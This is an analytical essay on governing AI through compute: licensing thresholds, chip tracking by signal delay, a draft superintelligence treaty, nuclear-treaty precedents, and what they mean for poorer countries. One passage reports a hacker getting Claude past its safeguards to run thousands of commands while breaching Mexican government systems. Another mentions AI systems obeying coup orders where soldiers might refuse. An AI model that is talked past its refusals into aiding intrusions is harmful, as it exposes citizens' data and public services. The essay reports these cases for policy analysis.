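The best-known early case for governing AI through computing power is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, quotes the 2024 paper's central argument that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". For example, a large data centre uses a noticeable amount of electricity, and a supplier can refuse to sell a chip.

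Suppose a company in São Paulo wants to train a large model under a full licensing system. The manufacturer of its chips has already recorded their serial numbers and owner in an international register. The company works out how many operations the training will take, and needs permission only if the number exceeds a set threshold. In that case, it must describe its plans and safeguards to a licensing authority and wait for approval. During the training, inspectors or devices on the chips check that the machines are still in São Paulo and are doing the work described. If the company has lied, the authority can fine it, stop it from buying more chips or, under some proposals, make its chips slow down or stop.

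Sastry and colleagues offered most of these measures as options to explore, and warned that control over compute could also "prop up the powerful". Much depends on where the authority sets the threshold and who its members are.

### How much computing a threshold would cover

An H100 running at the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, performs about 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a year. Reaching the abandoned three-tier plan's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would therefore take about 7,900 H100-years. A company with 50,000 chips could reach it in 58 days, while one with 750 would need over ten years.

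Newer chips shorten these times. One B200 equals about 2.3 H100s by the ratings in the American rules, so 50,000 B200s would need about 25 days. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can roughly double the speed again. A limit on TPP would not account for this gain, because TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers.

Better training methods matter even more over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and 750 H100s could train it in under five months. After seven years, 16 H100s could do it in under three months.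 An authority that wanted to control the same abilities would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each cut would extend the rules to smaller and poorer users.

Few developing countries could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations now. Gomes cites a count of 39 countries that host public cloud regions, only 30 of which offer AI chips. Gomes also cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. The most likely candidates besides China are India and Malaysia. India's government has arranged subsidised access to more than 38,000 AI chips, but they are of several kinds and many users share them. With their servers and cooling, 50,000 H100s might draw 70 megawatts, a twentieth of Malaysia's data-centre capacity, but much of that capacity serves foreign customers. Brazil and Indonesia could build such a cluster within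 a few years if they could get the chips. In Malawi, the chips alone would cost about a tenth of a year's national output.

More countries could reach the threshold by renting chips. At $2 an hour for each chip, 7,900 H100-years would cost about $140 million, which Nigeria could afford for a national project. But the machines would be abroad, so the authority in the country hosting them might decide whether the project could go ahead.

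### Checking where the chips are

A register works only if chips can be traced after they are sold. American prosecutors have alleged that smugglers sent advanced chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to show that the chips had not gone to prohibited destinations.

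The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). In early December, the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The act was not yet law on 5 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

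The Chip Security Act is milder than its title suggests. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips as three ways to comply. According to ZDNet Korea, the committee's version does not force companies to fit tracking devices or remote off-switches. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that "periodic" audits give cheaters time to move the evidence. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits as well as periodic ones.

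Location signals rely on the speed of light. A server sends a chip a question, and the chip replies with a digital signature that no other machine can produce. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was in Johor and not in China.

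The test is less useful where internet connections are poor. A message from Lilongwe may take a roundabout route, and the delay would make it seem that the chip could be much farther away. A slow reply therefore can't establish whether the chip has been moved. The bill would require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security if, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. An honest university in Malawi could come under suspicion because of its internet connection, unless officials accepted other proof.

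The American chip industry's association had called tracking "potentially infeasible". On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its own tracking tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool runs on the customer's servers and sends data to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool estimates location from signal delays and already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

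A Malaysian cloud company will thus report continuously to an American supplier to satisfy American auditors. But the location check reveals much less than a physical inspection, and it could help Malaysia. If officials in Washington could see where each chip was, they would have less reason to treat every Malaysian buyer as a possible smuggler and demand a licence, though they have not promised to relax that requirement in return.

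### A treaty run by two countries

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they call their numbers guesses.

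The draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the American plan's 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, and require approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the American rule of November 2026 starts at 47 times their computing power. A 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would hardly affect Africa, but the 16-H100 limit could cover a university cluster in Ghana or a weather service in Bangladesh.

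Scher and colleagues chose the figure because 16 H100s, used very efficiently with 8-bit numbers, would take two years to reach the banned level. At the slower speed assumed above, they would take five years. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them over the internet. According to the draft's commentary, this is a light burden because many cloud customers already work that way. The burden would be heavier for a university whose internet connection often fails.

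Governments would have 120 days to register their clusters and would update the register every 90 days. Before a training run in the middle range could start, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be present and approve it in writing. The treaty's technical staff would see the training code and data. If a Kenyan hospital group trained a large model on patient records, foreign officials could examine the records, though the draft would require access to be logged and forbid copying. The draft also allows exemptions for medical technology.

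The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, each with a veto, and they could admit others. The council could amend the treaty without a vote by the treaty's other members, who could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues say that this arrangement reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", and that a small council can react quickly.

The draft's limits are fairer than its voting rules. American, Chinese and Indian laboratories would all be barred from training models above the same threshold, but only the United States and China could enforce that limit on each other. Any member could request a surprise inspection, but both powers would have to approve it, so India could not have an American site inspected without American consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as a model, a surprise inspection goes ahead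 unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it.

### States that refuse, leave or cheat

Cullen O'Keefe's essay *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a club of states that would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping outsiders, mainly by controlling access to chips, from undercutting the first two commitments. The essay is an outline and does not set voting rules. A poor country that stayed out could lose access to chips and perhaps some of the benefits.

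The draft treaty goes further by requiring members to normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and to get authorisation before selling non-members any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. That includes the processors in most modern phones and laptops, and the article does not distinguish bare chips from finished products. A country without a chip industry could hardly refuse to sign. Under Krasner's distinction, signing would look more like submitting to an imposed rule than accepting a contract.

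Leaving would be just as hard, because a state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable all its large clusters before it went. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and does not oblige a departing state to hand anything over.

Members could use diplomatic pressure, sanctions and, as a last resort, force against a state that seemed to be developing superintelligence. The draft says force must be necessary and proportionate, must stop when the danger ends, and must not be used to conquer territory or change a government. But a single member could decide to use force, and the council would review the decision. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

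The draft also lowers the standard of proof by presuming that anyone who develops AI above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The same presumption would apply to an overambitious laboratory in Lagos and to a government deliberately racing to build superintelligence, though the response would still have to be proportionate.

The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter as its legal authority. The charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject its use against a distant threat. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could kill everyone before a victim could respond. If they are right about the danger, a country that refuses the rules also endangers billions of people who have no vote there. A government that doubts the danger would see the draft as two powers claiming the right to decide when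 they may attack it.

Gomes proposes a gentler sequence of penalties. An operator that missed a scheduled report would have its chips restricted but not shut off. It would lose its certification if violations continued. Serious violations would go to a multilateral body, which could prompt states to impose export controls. The proposal does not include military force.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allowed the five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any. In exchange, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

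Inspection duties are also unequal. Members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material, while the five weapon states have only voluntary agreements and choose which facilities to open. The agency has the right to verify the fuel at a Mexican power station, for example, but can inspect an American station only if the United States has offered it. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

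The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably made the world safer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built and joined the treaty in 1991. Developing countries benefited as much as any others from having neighbours without nuclear weapons.

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have kept their commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty less fully than the other members have. The United States and Russia have scrapped most of their Cold War warheads, but all five states still have nuclear weapons and several are modernising them. The other members lost their best means of pressing for disarmament in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

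The promise to share nuclear technology brought some benefits. Kinshasa received Africa's first research reactor in 1959 under Atoms for Peace, the American programme whose name O'Keefe's title echoes. The IAEA has since helped poor countries with cancer treatment and pest control, but it funds this work mainly through voluntary contributions. South Africa is still the only African country with a working nuclear power station.

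### India's exemption

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it called discriminatory. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on conditions for sales. The countries that needed to buy were not members at first. From 1992 the group generally required buyers that the treaty did not recognise as nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

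In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and to continue its pause in nuclear testing, but kept its weapons and its military reactors. It could now buy fuel and technology that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to obtain. Pakistan wanted similar treatment but did not get it.

There was a case for the exemption, because it put more Indian reactors under inspection and India had a much better non-proliferation record than Pakistan, where the scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had run a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Washington also wanted India as a partner against a rising China. The United Arab Emirates likewise received a higher status under the American chip rules in 2026 because of both its safeguards and its strategic value. Malawi lacks that strategic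 value, so it could not get similar treatment however carefully it guarded its machines.

The deal also put pressure on India to vote against Iran at the IAEA. In January 2006 the American ambassador in Delhi warned publicly that Congress might reject the deal if India did not. India voted against Iran the following month. It may have had its own reasons, but a formal vote is worth less to a country that needs something from a more powerful member.

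### Weapons claims and the invasion of Iraq

Iraq's case shows both why inspections are necessary and how governments can misuse suspicion. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, which routine inspections missed. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors uncovered the programme and destroyed much of what remained. Iraq obstructed them for years, and in 1998 the United States and Britain bombed the country.

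In 2002 the American and British governments said Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors returned that November. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme after three months of work, and that documents about uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said his team needed months more.

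The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Security Council had not passed a new resolution authorising it, though the United States and Britain argued that earlier ones were enough. American-led investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

The inspectors were right about Iraq's nuclear programme, but they had no power to stop the war. A compute treaty could have the same weakness, even with good technical staff. Its evidence might also be harder to interpret, because inspectors can count chips but cannot easily tell what a model trained in secret was for. Scher and colleagues include the 1998 bombing among their precedents for force, but not the 2003 invasion. Their ban on regime change would formally prohibit a war like that one. But in 2003 the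 governments that wanted war also decided what the evidence meant, and the draft would let a member interpret the evidence and act on it before the council reviewed its action.

### How Brazil and Argentina inspected each other

Brazil and Argentina found another solution. In the 1970s both had military governments and rival nuclear programmes, and neither intended to join a treaty it considered unequal. Each learned to enrich uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, at much higher concentrations, a bomb. After civilians returned to power in the 1980s, the two presidents visited each other's sensitive nuclear sites, and their scientists began to exchange information.

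In 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint inspection agency, ABACC. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the other country check its facilities. A commission with two members from each country supervises the work. Neither country has a special status, and each has experts who know from their own nuclear programme what a country would try to hide if it cheated.

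A further agreement that year gave the IAEA the right to inspect alongside ABACC and reach its own conclusions, so the regional agency supplemented international inspection rather than replacing it. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

The joint inspection system run by Argentina and Brazil gave both countries more say over how inspectors worked. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA see its enrichment machines in full, to protect commercial secrets, and the two sides compromised. Neither country has accepted the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted their joint system as a substitute for the protocol, for the time being, when members considered sales of enrichment technology. Critics can fairly say that this leaves a gap in inspections, though neither country has built a nuclear weapon.

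It helped that the two countries were close to equals, that relations were already improving, and that both had facilities to inspect. Two neighbours with hardly any AI chips would have little for each other to inspect and nothing to offer a distant supplier in return.

### Ways to share control

Governments have tried most of the safeguards against domination in some other field. They have tried very few of them on AI chips.

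| Safeguard | Use in other fields | Use for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on equal terms for all members | Chemical weapons, since 1997 | None |
| Regional inspection body | ABACC; Euratom in the European Union | None |
| Elected seats for states without the technology | IAEA board | None |
| Technical help promised by treaty | IAEA programmes | None |
| Shutdown only with several parties' consent | Similar locks on nuclear weapons, within one state | None |
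| Location checks by the manufacturer | Tracking of vehicles and other equipment | Nvidia's tool, on over 100,000 chips |

Shared benefits are the easiest to promise. A treaty could guarantee poorer members a quota of computing time, free use of approved models, or money for their own data centres. The nuclear record suggests that the treaty should specify the amount and the deadline, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty specified neither. A quota also leaves the recipient dependent if the supplier can withdraw it during a dispute.

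Votes would give non-producers more lasting influence. The IAEA's board has 35 members, including elected states from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and none has a veto. Scher and colleagues say their two-member council "emulates" this board, but the two have little in common. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, prefers a framework centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls. A UN assembly would give Malawi a vote equal to China's. The United States would probably not let such a body decide on its exports, so a board with weighted or reserved seats is more realistic.

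Regional verification is closest to what Brazil and Argentina did. Gomes proposes that bodies under the African Union, the South-East Asian group ASEAN and the South American bloc Mercosur check AI hardware in their own regions, settle disputes and adapt the standards to local law. Gomes warns that without such bodies, poorer countries would have "verification infrastructure that the Global South can use but cannot govern". Smaller states would share experts and equipment, on the model of the regional registries that distribute internet addresses.

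The internet address registries are an awkward model for a body that certifies chips. AFRINIC, the African registry, fell into a long legal dispute with a company that held millions of its addresses. It lost its working board in 2022, a court in Mauritius put it into receivership in 2023, and its members could not elect a new board until September 2025. A chip certifier would grant permissions worth even more than addresses, so it would need secure funding and protection from lawsuits by the companies it inspected.

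A regional body also needs suppliers to accept its findings. If African inspectors certified a data centre in Nairobi and the US Commerce Department still blocked chip exports to it, the certificate would be of little use. ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, gained recognition partly because the IAEA checked the same sites. An African body could start similarly, with joint inspections and a written promise from exporting countries to accept the results or explain why not. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa could test this on a few data centres without waiting for a world treaty.

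The technical proposals would limit what inspectors need to see. Gomes describes a design called FlexHEG, in which a tamper-resistant processor beside the AI chip could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the data. A Kenyan hospital could then show that it had obeyed the rules while keeping its patients' records private. No such system protects the most powerful AI chips today. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop one that could withstand attacks by a capable state, and older chips would stay in use without that protection.

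The same hardware could let outsiders shut down a country's machines remotely. Gomes therefore wants any shutdown to require the agreement of several parties and a public record of the decision, under rules that expire unless members renew them. Sastry and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement, in which a chip would obey certain instructions only if several keyholders had signed them. A developing country would gain much more from this if its own regional body held one of the keys. If the United States and China held all the keys, both would have to agree before shutting down the country's machines, but its own government could not block them.

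## The argument that outside rules protect poorer countries

Supporters of a compute treaty run by the United States and China could argue that it would make Malawians safer, even though it would give them almost no say. If criminals used a powerful AI model to shut down a country's hospitals, the government's freedom from outside rules would not help the patients. Defenders of export controls and company safeguards can make the same argument, which is strongest for countries with few defences of their own.

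### Too little time to prepare

Regulators and developers are unlikely to stop every dangerous model, so many AI governance specialists also want societies to prepare for misuse. They call this "societal resilience". A resilient country has engineers who can restart a power grid after a cyberattack, laboratories that can recognise an unusual disease, and officials who know whom to call at an AI company.

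Some writers on AI safety argue that most developing countries cannot build defences against AI misuse by 2030. A government can copy another country's airport security or buy protective software, but trusted institutions and trained staff take many years to develop. A model released in California can soon reach criminals and militias almost anywhere. A developer that considers only American defences might therefore release a model that is safe enough for Americans but not for the Congolese.

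In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) also argue that weak institutions and recurring wars make many of these countries especially vulnerable. Three of its five authors have links to the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, so the worry is not confined to rich countries. Some researchers doubt that armed groups in poor countries could obtain the most advanced AI weapons. Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign powers often arm such groups, that fighters adapt commercial products, and that prices fall over time. They mention Sudan, where Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates are accused of supplying drones and weapons to the warring sides.

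The Emirates deny this. The example is still a problem for the claim that American chip controls protect people like the Sudanese. Those controls normally deny advanced chips to a Sudanese hospital but let the Emirati government receive them without a licence.

The resilience argument also applies more to some countries than others. India has many more engineers and stronger institutions than the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a country with few computerised services offers attackers fewer targets. Most importantly, the hackers who threaten Congolese hospitals could be anywhere, so the argument supports being careful about releasing models, but not refusing chips to a university in Kinshasa.

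### Seizures of power with foreign AI

A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers who obey orders and officials who keep ministries running, but AI could reduce that need. Abungu and colleagues point out that an AI system may be less likely than a soldier to refuse an order out of conscience. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely leaders of such a coup, and warns that one could happen even in an established democracy.

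In 2026 other writers argued that such seizures of power will come first in countries that use the most advanced AI without producing it. They reason that laws and company policies mainly protect people in the country that produces the AI. Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance, for example, protects Americans. A government that depends on foreign models can also do little to correct or replace them. A foreign company or state might help a local faction take power in return for minerals or diplomatic support.

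These writers cite the United Fruit Company, an American firm with large estates in Guatemala. It lobbied against the land reforms of the elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, before the CIA helped to overthrow him in 1954. Historians still disagree about how much the company mattered compared with Washington's fear of communism. More recently, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia track their opponents, which Huawei denied.

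The prediction that AI-enabled coups would happen first in dependent countries is reasonable but untested, because no known coup has depended on AI. The closest case is Lakana 360, the surveillance system in Mali, but Mali's officers had taken power years earlier by ordinary means. There is also reason to doubt the prediction, since most heads of leading AI projects work in the United States or China, and a state with few automated systems gives a plotter less to take over.

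If this is right, it weakens the case for some outside rules, because foreign companies and governments are among the possible accomplices and giving them more control over a country's AI could increase the danger. The case is stronger for rules that bind the producers, such as a duty to protect foreigners from political surveillance as firmly as their own citizens.

### Cyberattacks on Costa Rica and Mexico

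In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti broke into Costa Rican government systems, locked the data and demanded a ransom. According to the World Bank's *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, the attack crippled more than 20 agencies, lasted nearly two months and cost about 2.4 per cent of annual GDP, roughly twice the cost that Lagarda and Verastegui estimated for being on the money-laundering grey list. Costa Rica became the first country to declare a national emergency over a cyberattack.

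AI had no known part in the attack, so AI rules would not have prevented it. The case shows only how much damage hackers can do to a small middle-income state.

AI did play a part in an attack in Mexico that began in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found that a hacker had used Claude to break into the federal tax authority, the electoral institute, several local governments and a water utility. The 150 gigabytes of stolen data included voter files and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives Gambit's fuller account, in which a small group attacked nine agencies until mid-February 2026 and also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

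Some of this is disputed. The electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied one, and OpenAI said its tools had refused to help. Gambit also had a reason to seek attention, because it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published the research. But Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and accepted that the attacker had got past its safeguards.

Mexicans were relying on protections that an American company had designed and their government did not control. Those protections were worth having, because Claude refused some requests, but it still ran thousands of commands on government networks. The hackers also exploited at least 20 weaknesses in the Mexican systems, so better maintenance of those systems might have stopped them. Chip controls would have made no difference, because the attackers were using a model over the internet.

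### Preparedness in rich and poor countries

According to the World Bank book, median scores in the 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index were about 45 out of 100 for low-income countries, 63 for lower-middle-income countries, 66 for upper-middle-income countries and 94 for high-income countries. The index measures commitments, such as laws, agencies and training programmes, which do not guarantee protection. Ecuador gained more than 60 points between 2020 and 2024, but an attack in 2023 kept most of its overseas voters from reaching the online voting system before the polls closed.

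Health defences follow a similar pattern. *Socioeconomic inequality and decomposition of core capacity in global health security* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores for 2021 on an index of readiness for epidemics and other health emergencies. High-income countries averaged 50.7 out of 100, upper-middle-income countries 39.9 and low-income countries 26.4. In the paper's statistical breakdown, differences in health systems accounted for more of this inequality than differences in national income. An ordinary clinic that treats everyone may therefore do more against an engineered disease than a specialised programme. The index is an imperfect guide, since the United States ranked first in 2021 even though it already had one of the worst COVID-19 death rates in the rich world.

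Some poorer countries are improving quickly. GHS Index's *2026 Africa Health Security Index* reports that the African average rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5. Low-income countries have also made the largest recent gains in cybersecurity commitments. But *Advancing IHR capacities in the DRC* reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo gave itself an average of 36 per cent in a 2022 review of its capacity for health emergencies, and found no capacity in four of the 15 areas. The global average in the 2024 reports was 64, according to the World Health Organization.

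These scores don't measure readiness for AI. They support the claim that the poorest states cannot prepare in time, but that claim is much weaker for countries like Brazil, India or Ecuador.

### Safety capacity as a support for sovereignty

Developing countries could also build more of the protection themselves. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that poorer states can pursue both safety and growth. They say that safe systems earn the trust of users and investors, and that taking part in international rule-making strengthens a country's sovereignty. They cite India, which used its 2023 G20 presidency to promote public digital systems with safeguards built in from the start.

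The abstract of *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025) argues that a country with its own safety priorities can achieve "robust digital sovereignty". It recommends that regional bodies pool their scientists, and that researchers study local problems, such as how models behave in local languages, instead of repeating work done elsewhere.

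In Krasner's terms, this would mainly strengthen domestic sovereignty, a government's ability to regulate what happens in the country. It could also help a government resist outside authority. If Kenyan experts can test a model in Kiswahili, Kenya's government does not have to accept a developer's assurance that the model is safe, or an American official's judgement that it is dangerous.

Wiaterek and colleagues rely on older technologies for evidence. Their best example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-payment service, whose success they attribute partly to institutional backing and strong security. M-PESA began with British aid money and technology from the British company Vodafone, but Kenya's central bank decided whether it could operate and on what terms, so a country can regulate a technology it did not invent. Their other main example, the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, cost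 over $2 billion and never produced power. They blame its failure on neglect of local risks, but allegations of corruption and the Chernobyl disaster also helped end the project.

These examples make the claim plausible but don't prove it for AI. A government can also use local capacity against its citizens, as when Uganda's financial intelligence agency had charities' bank accounts frozen before an election.

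### Building capacity or withholding technology

Some protective rules still help a country after they end. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has given 32 of the least developed countries and six small island states training, fellowships and tools for handling cyberattacks. A state keeps most of those skills if the programme ends. An export ban provides no such skills, so the country is no better able to defend itself when a rival supplier appears.

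Withholding a model can still protect people, as when a developer holds back a dangerous one while software companies fix the flaws it has found. It is much harder to see how Ethiopians benefit when Anthropic leaves their country off its list of supported countries. An engineer in Addis Ababa who wants to check how Claude handles dangerous requests in Amharic has no ordinary way to open an account. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* discusses shared access to models as a practical way for poorer countries to contribute to safety work.

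Withholding AI from a country may also do it lasting economic harm. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that, if AI comes to dominate the economy and statecraft, countries without their own leading models may permanently lose their bargaining power. The essay assumes rapid AI progress, so it warns of one possible future. But a rule meant to protect a country by keeping it from developing AI could contribute to that outcome.

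Countries that accept help with capacity-building may also be expected to make political concessions. In 2023 the United States promised Costa Rica $25 million to improve its cyber defences. Later that year Costa Rica barred 5G suppliers based in countries outside the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty. The ban excluded Huawei. Costa Rica had its own security reasons, and there is no public evidence that the money depended on the ban, but the decision suited the US government. Donors' security interests affected aid in similar ways after 2001.

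### The responsibility to protect

Governments have faced a harsher version of this problem when deciding whether to intervene to stop mass killing. The UN failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994. In 1999 NATO, the Western military alliance, bombed Yugoslavia to protect Kosovo's Albanians without UN Security Council approval. Canada then set up an international commission, led by Gareth Evans of Australia and Mohamed Sahnoun of Algeria, to decide when outsiders may act.

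The commission's 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, treated sovereignty as a duty as well as a right. A state must protect its people, and if it cannot or will not, the responsibility passes to other states. The commission allowed military force only against large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing that was under way or about to start. Force also had to be proportionate and a last resort, with protection as its main purpose and a reasonable chance of success.

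At the UN's 2005 World Summit, governments accepted a narrower principle that covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and a state was "manifestly failing" to protect its people. They also promised to help states build the capacity to protect their own people. But they left out the commission's tests for the use of force.

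Unsafe AI is not on the list, and governments have resisted adding to it. When Myanmar's generals obstructed foreign aid after a cyclone in 2008, France's foreign minister suggested using the principle to deliver the aid without their consent. China and Myanmar's neighbours opposed the idea, and many supporters of the principle feared that broadening it would destroy the agreement.

### How the aim widened in Libya

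In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters, and an armed revolt began. By mid-March his army was approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and he had threatened to show them no mercy. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, including South Africa, Nigeria and Gabon. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

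Air strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi within days, but the campaign lasted seven months. In April the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO must continue its operations while he remained in power. France dropped weapons to rebels. The African Union proposed a ceasefire and talks. Gaddafi said he accepted, but the rebels rejected the proposal because he would have stayed. The war ended soon after rebels captured and killed him in October.

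Defenders of the campaign argue that civilians could not have been safe under Gaddafi. This may be true, but by that reasoning any step that weakened him counted as protection, which left a limited mandate with almost no limit. In 2016 a committee of the British parliament concluded that the intervention had drifted into regime change, and that the government had not checked whether the threat to civilians was as great as it seemed. By then rival governments were fighting over Libya, and weapons from its arsenals had reached rebels in Mali. British ministers had to answer to that committee, but Libyans had no similar way to question them.

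### Brazil's reply

In November 2011 Brazil sent the UN a paper called *Responsibility while protecting*. It accepted that outsiders may sometimes have to use force, but asked for stricter control over how they use it:

- states should exhaust peaceful means first;
- the Security Council, or in exceptional cases the General Assembly, should authorise any force;
- the mandate should set limits on the legal basis, the operations and the duration;
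- the action should not cause more harm than it was meant to prevent;
- the Council should monitor how states interpret the mandate, and hold them to account.

Western governments objected that allowing force only after everything else had failed could delay help until it was too late. Brazil accepted more flexibility but soon stopped campaigning for the idea, and the Council never adopted the monitoring system. Russia and China cited Libya when they began to veto resolutions on Syria. They had other reasons to support Syria's government, but the campaign in Libya had made their distrust easier to defend.

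Denying a country chips is far milder than using military force against it, so AI rules do not need every safeguard that a war does. But their purposes can widen as a war's can. American chip controls began as a measure against China's military and grew into a plan to ration computing power across most of the world. A rule that followed Brazil's principles would state the harm it is meant to prevent, expire unless its makers renewed it, and require regular reports on its effects in other countries. Someone other than the government that made the rule would judge whether it had stayed within its purpose.

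### Protection that citizens have authorised

Without outside rules, people in poorer countries are exposed to products they did not design and to armed groups that can misuse those products, but such rules leave them dependent on decisions that foreign officials and companies can make without consulting them. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* gives reasons rich countries may prefer to talk among themselves, including that small groups agree faster and that few countries produce the most advanced AI. Encode Justice (2025) replies that wider membership makes agreements more legitimate and leaves companies fewer places to escape the rules. Speed is a poor reason to exclude other countries from making permanent rules, though it is a good reason to act alone in an emergency.

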